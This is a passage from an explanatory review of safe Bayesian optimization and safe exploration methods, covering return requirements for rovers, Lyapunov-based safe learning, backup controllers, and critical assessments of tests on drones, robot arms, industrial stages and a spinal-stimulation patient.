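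If the therapist treated 1,000 patients, an average rate of 3.95 per cent would mean that about 40 had at least one unsafe session, whereas a valid guarantee with $\delta = 0.01$ permits an average of at most 10. If all the patients responded like the worst function, about 286 would have an unsafe session. These rates come from tests with the correct kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant, so they may not apply to the many robotics implementations that use no Lipschitz constant.

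Raising the constant a little does not reliably prevent unsafe runs. With a norm bound of 2.5, the multiplier in the determinant formula was always above 2.5, but 13.38 per cent of the runs on the worst function were still unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues did not report the same test for fixed values of 3 or 4. Reported successes with such values are hard to interpret because an engineer may have found a suitable multiplier or length scale through earlier trials on the same machine.

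The case for a fixed multiplier is weakest when an engineer can justify a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit. LoSBO then offers certainty, and it performed slightly better than SafeOpt with a multiplier of 2 in Fiedler and colleagues' tests. A therapist with an unfamiliar patient may know neither value. Choosing a multiplier of 2, 3 or 4 is then a clinical judgement about acceptable risk, and the therapist should not describe it to the patient as a 99 per cent guarantee.

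## What changes when a trial moves a machine through a series of states?

So far, each trial has left the system as it was, so the therapist could try any certified setting next. A rover or a walking robot can't do this, because every action changes its state, meaning its position, its speed and whatever else determines what it can do next. An action that harms nothing can still lead to a state with no safe way out. Certification therefore has to establish both that the next action is safe and that the machine can safely return afterward.

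### The requirement to return

A trial that moves a machine through a series of states can leave it in one from which it cannot return. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of skiing, where sensible skiers avoid slopes that lead into a valley without a lift. Most exploration algorithms when they wrote did not address this problem, because they relied on the assumption that a machine can eventually get from any state to any other. This property, called ergodicity, does not hold for a machine that can crash or get stuck.

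Moldovan and Abbeel require that a machine, when recalled, be able to return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability. One controller explores, and a separate return controller takes over when the machine is recalled. The probability accounts for both chance events and uncertainty about the surroundings.

Safety can depend on how often the machine enters a state or takes an action, so a simple list of safe states and actions may not be enough. Suppose a rover has a 2 per cent chance of getting stuck each time it crosses a patch of loose sand. It has a 96 per cent chance of crossing once and coming back, but only a 36 per cent chance of making 50 crossings without getting stuck.

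It also isn't enough for a way home to exist. Suppose a valley has two exits, one of which ends in a pit, and the rover can't tell which. A way home exists in either case, but any return controller has to pick an exit and will be wrong half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return controller that is reliable enough across all the possibilities.

The stricter condition used in practice can be very cautious. In one simulated grid world, an unknown square has five equally likely heights, one of which would block the way back. The true risk is 20 per cent, but the condition gives a figure of 40 per cent.

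They also simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on height data from a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. They used the fall in the entropy, or overall uncertainty, of the rover's height map to measure how much it learned.

| Required probability of return | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
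| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. The return requirement therefore improved exploration here. However, the best result came from accepting up to a 30 per cent chance of losing the rover, a risk few operators would take with a real one.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* introduces SafeMDP, an algorithm that combines the return requirement with SafeOpt's certificates. It assumes that the machine has an exact model of where each action leads but not of which states are safe. Like SafeOpt, it uses noisy measurements, a Gaussian process and a Lipschitz constant to certify that states are safe.

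A new state has to pass three tests. Given a set $S$ of states that the machine may already visit, the next set is

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = R_\varepsilon^{\text{safe}}(S) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S) \cap \bar{R}^{\text{ret}}\big(R_\varepsilon^{\text{safe}}(S), S\big).$$

The first part contains the states that the machine can certify as safe after learning the safety values on $S$ to within $\varepsilon$. The second contains the states it can reach from $S$ in one step. The third contains the states from which it can return to $S$, in any number of steps, by passing only through certified states. Repeating the operation gives a reachable set like the one for single trials, but smaller, because it excludes safe states that have no safe way back.

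Suppose a rover starts at square A on the following map, where the numbers are heights. It can move north, south, east or west. It can drop any distance without damage, but trying to climb more than one level would damage it.

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | A: 3 (start) | B: 3 | C: 2 |
| **South** | D: 1 | E: 5 | F: 1 |

D and F are at the same height, and the rover could stand on either without harm. A rover that checked only the next move might drop straight from A into D, but D's only neighbours are two and four levels higher, so it could never leave. F is also two levels below the start, but the rover can climb back through C and B one level at a time. E is out of reach because it is at least two levels above each of its neighbours. The set of permitted squares therefore grows from A to include B, then C, then F.

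In practice, the rover also has to deal with uncertain heights. Suppose B's height is known to be 3, but C's could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.3. Driving down to C is certainly harmless, but the climb back might be up to 1.5 levels. The rover must therefore narrow down C's height while it is still at B, before entering C.

SafeMDP also has stricter requirements for its seeds than SafeOpt. Each seed must be safe, and the machine must be able to travel between any two seeds without leaving the seed set. A single state where the machine can stay put meets this condition. In each round, the algorithm picks the most uncertain expander among the permitted states and moves the machine there by the shortest safe path. With valid confidence bounds, every state along the way is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the machine eventually explores everything it can safely reach and return from,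 to within accuracy $\varepsilon$.

The paper tests this on a simulated rover in a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm treats anything above 25 as unsafe. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version without the return requirement soon reached a state from which it had no safe path to its next target. A version that checked the return but not the slopes drove into the crater, and random exploration also ended in an unsafe move.

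This is a clear demonstration that a moving machine needs both checks, but it is weak evidence for the probability guarantee. The paper replaces the theoretical multiplier with a constant, which by its own formula is only about 1.41, and aims for safety in each round instead of over the whole run. It also says that the kernel settings had to be tuned to get both safety and satisfactory exploration on this grid. (Turchetta and colleagues later made this kind of search goal-directed with GoOSE.)

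### Exploring without a grid

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the return requirement from machines that jump between squares to machines that move continuously. The method assumes that the equations of motion are known but the location of the danger is not, as when a car of a known type drives among unknown obstacles. Before each measurement, it computes a path that starts in a known-safe set, passes through the measuring point and returns to that set within a fixed time. Every point on the path must have a lower confidence bound at or above the threshold.

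The measuring point can be any place on such a path where the confidence interval is at least $\varepsilon$ wide. This simple rule gives a much better limit on the number of measurements than SafeOpt's theorem. Each measurement adds at least $\varepsilon^2$ to the sum of the squared interval widths, and the information gain limits that sum to $C_1\beta_n^2\gamma_n$. Therefore

$$n\,\varepsilon^2 \le C_1\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n,$$

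and the number of possible decisions drops out. In the earlier example for which SafeOpt's theorem asked for about 700,000 trials, this limit is about 6,900. Since each outing takes a limited time, there is also a limit on how long the whole exploration lasts.

Some machines can't both explore fully and stay safe. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can turn in only one direction, with an obstacle ahead. The pendulum has to approach the obstacle to detect it, but once it is close enough to do so, it can't turn back. Their exploration guarantee therefore requires, roughly, that the machine can steer up to the edge of the certified region and away again. They say that many cars, wheeled robots and drones meet this condition. They ran their tests in simulation, with a simple wheeled vehicle and a car model.

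### Learning how the machine moves

SafeMDP and the method of Prajapat and colleagues both require knowing where each action leads. If the machine has to learn this as well, a path back that looks safe may not exist. This is then a problem for model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a model of how a machine moves and uses it to improve the controller by trial and error.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety as the ability to recover. Every controller has a region of attraction, a set of states from which the machine always returns to its target without leaving the set. For a controller that balances a pole, the target is the upright position, and the region contains the angles and speeds from which the controller can still return the pole to upright. Exploration is safe as long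 as the machine stays in this region.

To find such a region without simulating every path, they use a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The machine's energy is often a good candidate. If one step of the controller always lowers $v$, so that

$$v(x_{\text{next}}) < v(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } 0 < v(x) \le c,$$

then the machine keeps going "downhill" until it reaches the target, and all states with $v(x) \le c$ belong to the region of attraction. A question about the machine's whole future becomes a check of single steps.

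The machine's next state, $x_{\text{next}}$, can't be predicted exactly. The prediction combines a rough physical model with a Gaussian process that estimates the model's errors. The method therefore replaces $v(x_{\text{next}})$ with its upper confidence bound. It checks the condition on a fine grid of states, with an extra margin to cover the gaps between them.

Suppose a pole leans by $x$ degrees, its speed doesn't matter, and $v(x) = x^2$. The model predicts that one step of the controller reduces the lean to $0.8x$, with an error of at most $0.05x^2$. The lean is certain to shrink if

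$$0.8|x| + 0.05x^2 < |x|,$$

which holds for leans of up to 4 degrees. If more data reduce the possible error to $0.02x^2$, the region grows to 10 degrees.

The machine can also try actions that its current controller wouldn't choose. Suppose the pole leans 3 degrees and the model predicts that a certain push will take it to 3.5 degrees, give or take 0.3. The push makes the lean worse, but even the worst result, 3.8 degrees, is inside the 4-degree region. The machine can therefore learn from the push and then use the current controller as a backup controller to bring the pole back.

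The seed is now a controller instead of a setting. Someone has to supply an initial controller that is known to work in a small region around the target, perhaps one designed with the rough model. An earlier paper, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), showed how to learn the region without leaving it, but kept the controller fixed. The 2017 method also changes the controller, so the region can grow both because the model improves and because the controller does.

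If the confidence bounds are valid, the 2017 theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the estimated region lies inside the true one and that no exploratory action leads out of it. It also guarantees that the machine explores at least as much as an ideal learner given the effect of each safe action on $v$ to within $\varepsilon$. Both learners use the same Lyapunov function, so a badly chosen function can still keep the region small.

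Nobody can compute this ideal version efficiently. The practical version optimizes the controller first and then checks how large its region is, which loses the exploration guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested it on a simulated pendulum, using a rough model that understated the mass and left out friction. After 50 data points, a small neural network controlled the pendulum much better than the initial controller did, and the pendulum had never fallen. The estimated region had grown and still lay inside the true one.

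That is encouraging for so little data, but a pendulum has only two state variables, its angle and speed, and the grid check becomes impractical with many more. With 100 grid values for each variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 grid points and a robot with six state variables needs a trillion. The test also used a fixed multiplier of 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this is meant to give high probability for each state separately, not for all states together.

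### Checking one action at a time

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) applies the Lyapunov condition while the machine is running. The engineer starts with a linear model of the process, accurate only near its usual operating point, and a controller that stabilizes that model. A Gaussian process learns what the linear model leaves out. At every time step, the method solves a small optimization problem to find the input closest to the controller's choice that would still reduce $v$ by a set fraction, even with the largest plausible model error.

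The method was tested on two simulated systems. On an artificial system with two state variables, the certified set grew by 27.7 per cent over 12 iterations, with no violations. The second system had three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45 and 87 per cent. One level fell to 44.8 per cent without the safety check, but with the check all three stayed within their limits for about 2,000 seconds.

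The lack of violations doesn't show that the certificates were valid. During the first three iterations on the artificial system, the model's nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value at only 37 per cent of the test points, so the initial certificates relied on error estimates that were usually too small.

The exact Gaussian process was also too slow for the tanks, which need a new input every second, because each query took about 66 seconds. A simplified version took about 0.03 seconds, but its intervals for one tank contained only about 83 per cent of the true values. If no input satisfies the safety condition, the optimization can relax it at a penalty, but the guarantee then doesn't apply. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on well-calibrated uncertainty and that their guarantees don't properly account for risk that builds up over a whole run.

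*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) is designed for much larger problems, including controllers that work from camera images. It learns a probabilistic model of the machine. It makes optimistic assumptions about how the machine might move when choosing what to explore, but assumes the worst when checking the safety constraints. A plan can therefore pursue an uncertain benefit as long as its safety doesn't depend on an escape that might fail.

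As and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics and constraints are regular enough, ActSafe stays safe while it learns and finds a near-optimal controller in finite time. For image-based control, they use a practical variant built on recent reinforcement learning methods. They report that it stays safe during learning and achieves state-of-the-art results on standard simulated benchmarks. These results show that the approach can work at this scale, but not that a large learned model meets the theorem's conditions.

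### Using a backup to reach separate safe regions

All the methods above expand outwards from the seed. This is why the therapist could not certify 0.9 from the left on the earlier dial, even though every setting up to 1.5 was safe. If the dial controlled a machine, an engineer could start a trial at 1.5, watch what happened and switch to a trusted controller at the first sign of danger.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, turn this idea into an algorithm. It needs no model of how the machine moves. The decision is a setting of the controller, and the safety value of a trial is the lowest value that a safety quantity reaches during the whole run, for instance the smallest distance from an obstacle. SafeOpt learns only this one number from each trial. GoSafe also uses the states that the machine passes through. It works in three stages:

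1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state until it has explored the safe settings connected to the seed.
2. It starts trials from other states as well, to learn which settings are safe from which states. These combinations provide the backup controllers.
3. It tries settings that it can't certify. If the machine reaches the border of the states for which a backup is known, the algorithm switches to the backup.

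If a trial in the third stage ends without an interruption, the new setting was safe. It becomes a new seed, and SafeOpt explores the region around it. A setting whose trial was interrupted could still be safe, so GoSafe may try it again once it has more backups.

The second stage is the bottleneck, because the algorithm has to explore combinations of settings and states. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, say that this is feasible only for systems with very few state variables, and that more than three are challenging. Their algorithm finds backups without extra trials, by recording the states it passes through in ordinary safe ones. This works because if a run with setting $a$ was safe from start to finish, then $a$ is also safe from every state along the way, provided that the future depends only on the present state.

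During an uncertain trial, the machine is in some state $x$. The trial may continue as long as the records contain a state $x_s$, visited in a safe run with setting $a_s$, such that

$$\ell(a_s) \ge L_x\big(\lVert x - x_s \rVert + \Xi\big)$$

for every safety constraint. Here $\ell(a_s)$ is the lower bound on the safety value of $a_s$, $L_x$ limits how fast this value can change with the state, and $\Xi$ is the furthest that the machine can move between two measurements.

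Suppose a robot arm's backup setting is certain to keep it at least 10 centimetres from a wall when started from a recorded position. Moving the starting position by 1 centimetre can reduce that distance by at most 2 centimetres, and the arm moves at most 1 centimetre between measurements. The trial can then continue while the arm is within 4 centimetres of a recorded position, because $2 \times (4 + 1) = 10$. If the next measurement finds the arm further away, it can be at most 5 centimetres from that position. The backup still works from there, but the guaranteed distance from the wall has fallen to zero. The term $\Xi$, here 1 centimetre, accounts for the movement between measurements so that the trial switches to the backup in time.

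### What the backup requires

GoSafeOpt keeps SafeOpt's assumptions, including a safe seed and a bound on the RKHS norm, and adds several about the machine. The user must measure the whole state often enough and know $L_x$ and $\Xi$. The recorded state must also contain everything that affects what happens next. If a motor overheats over several runs and the state doesn't include its temperature, a backup that worked in an earlier run may fail later.

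The safety constraint must also depend on the worst moment of a run, not on a total. Sukhija and colleagues point out that if harm accumulates, a run can be safe before the switch and safe after it, yet still exceed the limit overall. The method therefore can't enforce a limit on the total dose of a drug. The therapist has a more basic problem, because a pulse of current that hurts the patient does so before anyone can switch to a backup. The method suits machines in which danger builds up visibly and a controller can still avert it.

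A backup also doesn't guarantee that the search finds the best safe setting. Under that setting, the machine may pass through states with no known backup, and the algorithm would then interrupt every trial of the setting. Baumann and colleagues therefore guarantee the global optimum only if the machine's path under the best setting stays away from the border of the states that the algorithm can learn to recover from. The guarantee for GoSafeOpt has a similar condition, which nobody can check before the search.

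### Tests on real robots

Baumann and colleagues used GoSafe to tune two numbers in the controller of a physical Furuta pendulum, which balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm. After 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials to learn backups, the algorithm began to try uncertain settings. It had to interrupt most of these trials, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller than the first, and the pole never fell at any point in the experiment.

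A constrained Bayesian optimization method, run for comparison, found a similar controller after 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. That method would be the better choice for a sturdy pendulum that anyone can set upright again, since GoSafe took over 120 trials to make a small improvement. But GoSafe's extra trials would be well worth running on a machine that breaks when it falls.

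GoSafeOpt has been tested more, first on a simulated robot arm with six state variables. Sukhija and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times, with 200 trials per run.

| Simulated task | Settings tuned | GoSafeOpt: safe trials | SafeOpt: safe trials | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 2 | 99.9% | 100% | GoSafeOpt close to the best setting known; SafeOpt hardly improved |
| Follow a path | 4 | 100% | 100% | GoSafeOpt considerably better |

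In the first task, the safe settings formed separate regions, and SafeOpt's region contained little that was better than its seed. GoSafeOpt's few unsafe trials all happened during its local search, which works like SafeOpt, and not while it was trying uncertain settings with a backup. Sukhija and colleagues suggest that SafeOpt might have had similar unsafe trials if it had started in the other region. In the path task, the constrained method again performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

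The next experiment used a real Franka Emika Panda, a seven-jointed arm that had to follow a path close to a wall. The experiment tuned three numbers that determine how stiffly the arm corrects its position. In three runs of 50 trials, neither GoSafeOpt nor a version of SafeOpt for larger problems had an unsafe trial. GoSafeOpt found the better controller, which reacted more strongly than the manufacturer's and followed the path more closely. In one trial, the arm moved towards the wall and the backup turned it away in time.

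The result shows that the method can run on a fast, fairly complex robot, but it is weaker evidence of how rare failures are. Even if the 150 trials were independent, zero violations would be compatible with an unsafe rate of up to about 2 per cent. Sukhija and colleagues chose the kernel settings, the multiplier and the rule for triggering the backup with the help of a simulator, then adjusted most of them in controlled experiments on the arm. They say the theoretical assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They also couldn't establish that this task had separate safe regions, so the arm's improvement may have come from jumping ahead within a single region that SafeOpt would have crossed more slowly.

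## How has the method performed on real machines and in medicine?

According to Stenger and colleagues, safe Bayesian optimization was first applied to robotics in 2016, when Berkenkamp and colleagues used it on a small drone. One of the drone tests ended in a crash, and that test is more informative about the method than the successful ones.

### The quadrotor

The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a quadrotor (four-rotor helicopter) with a proprietary built-in controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues added their own control law on top of it, which set how far the drone should tilt. They couldn't calculate the best settings for this law because they had no model of the built-in controller or the system's delays. Overhead cameras tracked each flight, and a laptop chose the next settings in under a second, so the trials ran one after another without human intervention.

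The first experiment tuned two gains. One sets how strongly the drone corrects an error in its position, and the other damps its speed. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and a cost added up its errors in position, speed, tilt and rotation over five seconds, together with the control effort. The same cost served as the safety measure, and a setting was safe if it did not perform much worse than the seed. (Read literally, the printed formula demands a cost 5 per cent below the seed's, which the seed itself cannot meet, but the text makes the intention clear.)

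The seed, with both gains at −0.4, flew the drone badly but stably. Somewhat lower gains would have made the drone unstable, and the search range also included positive gains that were certain to crash it. With a fixed multiplier of 2, the algorithm first tried settings very close to the seed, then spread out across the safe region, and finally concentrated on the best part of it. None of the 30 trials fell below the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues show with flight paths that the final controller was fast and smooth, but they give no percentage.

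The second experiment used a more sophisticated control law, again with two settings: a time constant, which determines how quickly the drone reacts, and a damping ratio, which determines how strongly it resists oscillation. This time the performance measure was position error alone. When that measure was also the only safety constraint, the algorithm lowered the time constant from 0.9 to values as low as 0.3. Such an aggressive controller amplifies measurement noise, and the drone crashed so badly that Berkenkamp and colleagues abandoned the run.

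They blame the choice of safety measure. The measure in the first experiment penalised fast rotation and strong control inputs, so a jittery controller scored poorly long before it became dangerous. Position error doesn't provide this early warning, because a jittery controller can still follow its target very closely.

They therefore added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone could rotate during a trial. Exploration then stopped before any violation, and the algorithm instead tried higher damping ratios, which allowed slightly faster reactions within the limit.

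The new constraint left little room for exploration. A one-metre move is difficult with less than about 0.4 radians per second of rotation, so the safety margin was usually below 0.1. Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed a prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the whole margin. With a multiplier of 2, a setting with a true margin of 0.1 would need five typical readings before its lower bound reached zero, unless trials at neighbouring settings also raised the bound.

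In the last experiments, the drone followed a circle with a radius of 1 metre. Its average position error had to stay below 0.2 metres, and the rotation limit still applied. The seed reacted too slowly, so the drone lagged behind its target and flew a smaller circle. With the drone flying at 1 metre per second, the algorithm corrected this without an unsafe trial.

Berkenkamp and colleagues then included speed in the model. The kernel related settings at different speeds, so trials at one speed gave evidence about slightly higher speeds. In each round they chose the highest speed at which the model could certify at least one setting as safe, and they reached 1.8 metres per second within both limits. The best settings became gentler as the speed rose, so keeping the best slow-speed controller would have been unsafe. In effect, the settings found safe at one speed provided the starting set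 for the next, which is sound only if the kernel correctly models how similar the speeds are.

### Legged robots, a race car and a precision machine

In 2023, Widmer and colleagues used safe Bayesian optimization to tune the gait and feedback parameters of walking robots together in the real world, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024). The same review reports that Bayesian optimization can handle only a small number of variables, which limits its use on such robots. Some researchers therefore compress a robot's many settings into a few combined ones before starting the search.

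In 2019, Wischnewski and colleagues tested the method on a race car, and wrong Gaussian process settings led to safety violations. Because the study reports violations, it is more informative about safety than another short run without an accident would have been.

The method suits factory machines because they repeat the same movement thousands of times and a bad controller can damage them. In 2021, König and co-workers adapted GoOSE to controller tuning. In 2024, König, Krishnadas and colleagues built on GoOSE again to adjust a controller while the machine is running (*Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*).

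Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, give the most detailed hardware comparison. They tuned four gains of an industrial positioning stage that has to settle to within less than a micrometre. They limited the average position error measured after each move. To limit vibration, they also required the strongest frequency component of the stage's speed error between 140 and 1,250 hertz to stay below a fixed value. All the learning algorithms used a fixed multiplier of 3, which they justify by saying that 2 or more is often enough in practice.

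| Method | Trials | Time (minutes) | Position error of the final controller (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on a grid | 50, then stopped | 253 | 136.7 |
| SafeOpt without a grid | 100 | 37 | 23.3 |
| GoOSE | 100 | 18 | 31.7 |
| Manufacturer's automatic tuner | – | 2 | 52.6 |

Ordinary SafeOpt did much worse than the manufacturer's tuner. It could only try settings on a grid, so it missed better ones in between. Finding the expanders was also slow, because the algorithm had to add an imaginary reading at every safe grid point in turn. By trial 50 each choice took 20 minutes, and Zagorowska and colleagues stopped the run.

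Their own version replaces the grid with a series of continuous searches. Its final error was 56 per cent below the tuner's and about a quarter below GoOSE's. It may have beaten GoOSE because it explored more of the safe region, as they suggest. But they tested only one final controller per method, at ten positions on the stage, and did not repeat the tuning, so luck could also explain part of the difference.

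Zagorowska and colleagues don't report how many constraint violations occurred in their hardware tests, which is a strange omission for a safety method. In their simulations, the model classified between 0.3 and 76 per cent of all settings as safe, depending on how the search for expanders began. They don't say how many of those settings were really safe. The 76 per cent came from the run with the fewest trials, which ended after only two rounds, so it probably reflects the prior more than evidence from the trials.

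### How discomfort becomes a constraint

A therapist has to turn pain into a number before an algorithm can limit it, whereas an engineer can measure rotation or vibration directly. Sui and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2015 test on recordings from rats by using muscle activity as a substitute. They described each electrode configuration with four numbers that gave the positions of the positive and negative electrodes, and they had fewer than three readings per configuration on average. The test put no animal at risk because the stimulations had already taken place.

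A human patient can simply answer a question. Suppose the patient rates the comfort of each setting from 0 to 10, and the therapist decides that a rating of 6 is the lowest acceptable. The safety function is then

$$g(x) = \text{average comfort rating at setting } x - 6,$$

and each answer is a noisy reading of it.

The safety constraint applies to a setting's average rating. If a setting averages 6.5 and its ratings have a standard deviation of 1, about 31 per cent of sessions will be rated below 6. This is harmless if the patient uses the scale inconsistently. But if the pain itself changes from day to day, the setting will hurt too much in nearly a third of sessions while still satisfying the constraint. The therapist would have to require an average of 8 to reduce that share to about 2 per cent.

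Asking only whether a setting hurts is easier for the patient but less useful for expanding the safe set. A "no" could mean the setting was comfortable or almost painful, and the therapist needs to know how close it was to painful when judging how far the next step can go.

### One patient, 564 trials

In 2018, Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt on a tetraplegic patient (paralysed in all four limbs), aiming to restore a useful grip. Over ten weeks the patient completed 564 trials, each with a stimulation pattern from an array of 32 electrodes. The algorithm chose the patterns using the patient's safety responses and comparisons of which patterns worked better.

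Sui and colleagues report that none of the patterns was unsafe. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 the patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen themselves. If the trials were evenly spaced, those 400 or so took seven weeks.

This result is encouraging, and few medical tests of the method are as long, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm. The patient practised a grip for ten weeks and may have improved with any reasonable stimulation. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a patient whose condition and responses do not improve. They compared the later trials with a fixed value for the physicians' best choice, so any gain from practice would make StageOpt look better. Alternating the two patterns during the final weeks would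 have separated the effect of the algorithm from that of practice.

The algorithm's safety certificates covered only the electrode pattern, but the frequency and amplitude of the current could also hurt the patient. Sui and colleagues searched those two settings exhaustively within a narrow range that people had chosen beforehand, so the safety of both depended on that range. They do not state the multiplier they used for the certificates.

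### Networks, aircraft and bioprocesses

The newest applications are in industries where experiments are expensive, and most have been tested only in simulation so far. Castell Blasco and Bouton describe their work on antennas as the first use of safe Bayesian optimization in mobile networks. They simulated 15 networks, made from five city maps with three levels of traffic, and ran each algorithm from 10 safe starting points for 60 trials. The algorithms tuned either an antenna's tilt or its beam width. A setting counted as safe if enough users received an acceptable signal.

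They set $\beta$ to 2, which in their formula gives a multiplier of only about 1.41. Under the model, the chance that the true value lies below the lower bound is then about 8 per cent for a single decision. They chose this value for search speed, because higher values led to too much exploration and lower ones got stuck, but it also determines which antenna settings count as safe.

The comparison measures how quickly each method finds a good setting but doesn't count safety violations, which would be easy to do in a simulator because it can calculate the true coverage for every setting. The comparison also scales each function using its true minimum and maximum, which an operator of a live network would have to estimate.

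Aircraft manufacturers build large sections of the fuselage separately, and the edges don't quite match when the sections come together. Actuators push and pull on one edge until it fits, but too much force can damage the composite material. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Tsai–Wu criterion, a standard formula for predicting when a composite will fail under combined stresses, as the safety constraint.

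One test used a statistical model of a fuselage in which two actuators could each apply 21 different forces, giving 441 combinations. The safe-set methods had no safety violations at either of two noise levels. A competing method that deliberately samples near the safety boundary chose unsafe forces in 21.5 per cent of its rounds at the lower noise level and 31.5 per cent at the higher one. The test is a fair demonstration of why the safe set matters, but the "true" safety values also came from a model, so the test cannot reveal an error in that model.

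The paper's main claim is that using a quantum algorithm to estimate averages speeds up the search. At the lower noise level, an ordinary safe-set method needed 2,500 readings to find the best forces, because it had to repeat each measurement many times to average out the noise. The quantum version needed 800. At the higher noise level, the ordinary method needed 8,000 readings and the quantum version needed 4,000.

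The quantum algorithm has to run the noisy process as a quantum operation, forwards and in reverse. A programmer could write a simulator that does this, but nobody can do it with an actuator pushing on a real fuselage. Liu and colleagues' suggestion that the algorithm would reduce the number of physical trials in a factory therefore does not follow. The physical hardware in their tests was an IBM quantum computer.

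In bioprocessing, where living cells make a drug, a bad trial usually ruins a batch rather than injuring anyone, so the methods are less strict. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development*, Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) simulated a culture of hamster ovary cells with eight adjustable settings. Their program shows an expert a range of possible recipes, with the predicted yield of each and the probability that it meets the quality limits, and the expert decides which to try.

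The method is constrained optimization in which a person makes the final choice, so it does not guarantee that the trials along the way are safe. It beat ordinary Bayesian optimization when the simulated expert had perfect knowledge of the process, an unrealistic condition. Stricker and colleagues say they did not design it to win such comparisons.

*Efficient Tuning of an Isotope Separation Online System Through Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a 2024 paper by Ramos Garces and colleagues, reports about 80 per cent fewer constraint violations when safe Bayesian optimization tuned a computational model of an isotope separator. The constraints were known only as met or not met, like a patient's yes-or-no answer about pain. The usual guarantees do not cover that case, so the group used simulations to help a Gaussian process learn the constraints. The reduction would be useful for many industrial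 processes, but about 20 violations remained for every 100 with the comparison method, so a patient could not accept it as a safety guarantee.

### How much do these results prove?

The table compares the applications that used a machine, a patient or recordings from animals, and for which the details are available.

| Application | Tested on | Settings tuned | Trials | Multiplier | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
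| Quadrotor | Hardware | 2 | 30 in the first experiment | Fixed at 2 | A crash when position error was the only constraint; otherwise none |
| Positioning stage | Hardware | 4 | 50 to 100 per method | Fixed at 3 | No count given |
| Spinal stimulation, rats | Recorded data | 4 | 300 | Not stated | No count given |
| Spinal stimulation, human | One patient | Pattern on 32 electrodes | 564 | Not stated | None |

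The clean runs are successes, and a plainly dangerous method would probably have failed in some of them, but they are short. If trials were independent, 30 without a violation would still be compatible with an unsafe rate of nearly 10 per cent per trial. For the 564 trials with the patient, the highest compatible rate is about 0.5 per cent.

Even those figures don't test the guarantee, because $\delta$ applies to whole runs. The ten weeks with one patient count as a single run, and one success is almost no evidence of whether the method fails in 1 per cent of patients or 20 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of runs contain a violation, researchers would need 299 runs in a row without one.

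The missing runs matter more because the multipliers were fixed. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that a constant multiplier roughly limits the risk in each trial, not over the whole run. With a multiplier of 2, the risk is about 2.3 per cent for a decision whose lower bound lies exactly at the threshold. If all 30 drone trials had been borderline in this way and their risks independent, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 50 per cent. Most trials lie well inside the safe region, so the real risk was surely much lower, but nobody can calculate it from the multiplier alone.

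Valid bounds have been tested very little on hardware. GoSafeOpt's robot-arm tests used a tuned multiplier, and the guarantee in Tokmak and colleagues' pendulum test covered each trial only separately. It is therefore unknown whether the determinant formula, which was very cautious in simulation, would let a real machine explore enough to improve.

Failures are also probably under-reported. A team whose robot breaks on the third trial is likely to change the length scale, start again, and publish the run that worked. The race-car study and the quadrotor crash are valuable because they give other engineers a cause of failure to check for.

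Better evidence would be hard to gather from patients but fairly easy to gather from small machines. Each quadrotor trial lasted five seconds, so 299 runs of 30 trials would take about twelve and a half hours of flying, plus time to reset the drone and replace its batteries.

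## What does caution cost, and when is a looser safety rule better?

A strict safety rule adds trials. Each one takes five seconds on a quadrotor, but the patient in the grip experiment needed ten weeks to complete 564. Under a strict rule, the method may also never reach the best safe decisions, someone has to prepare a model and a seed beforehand, and the computer may take too long to choose the next trial.

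### Trials spent finding the limit

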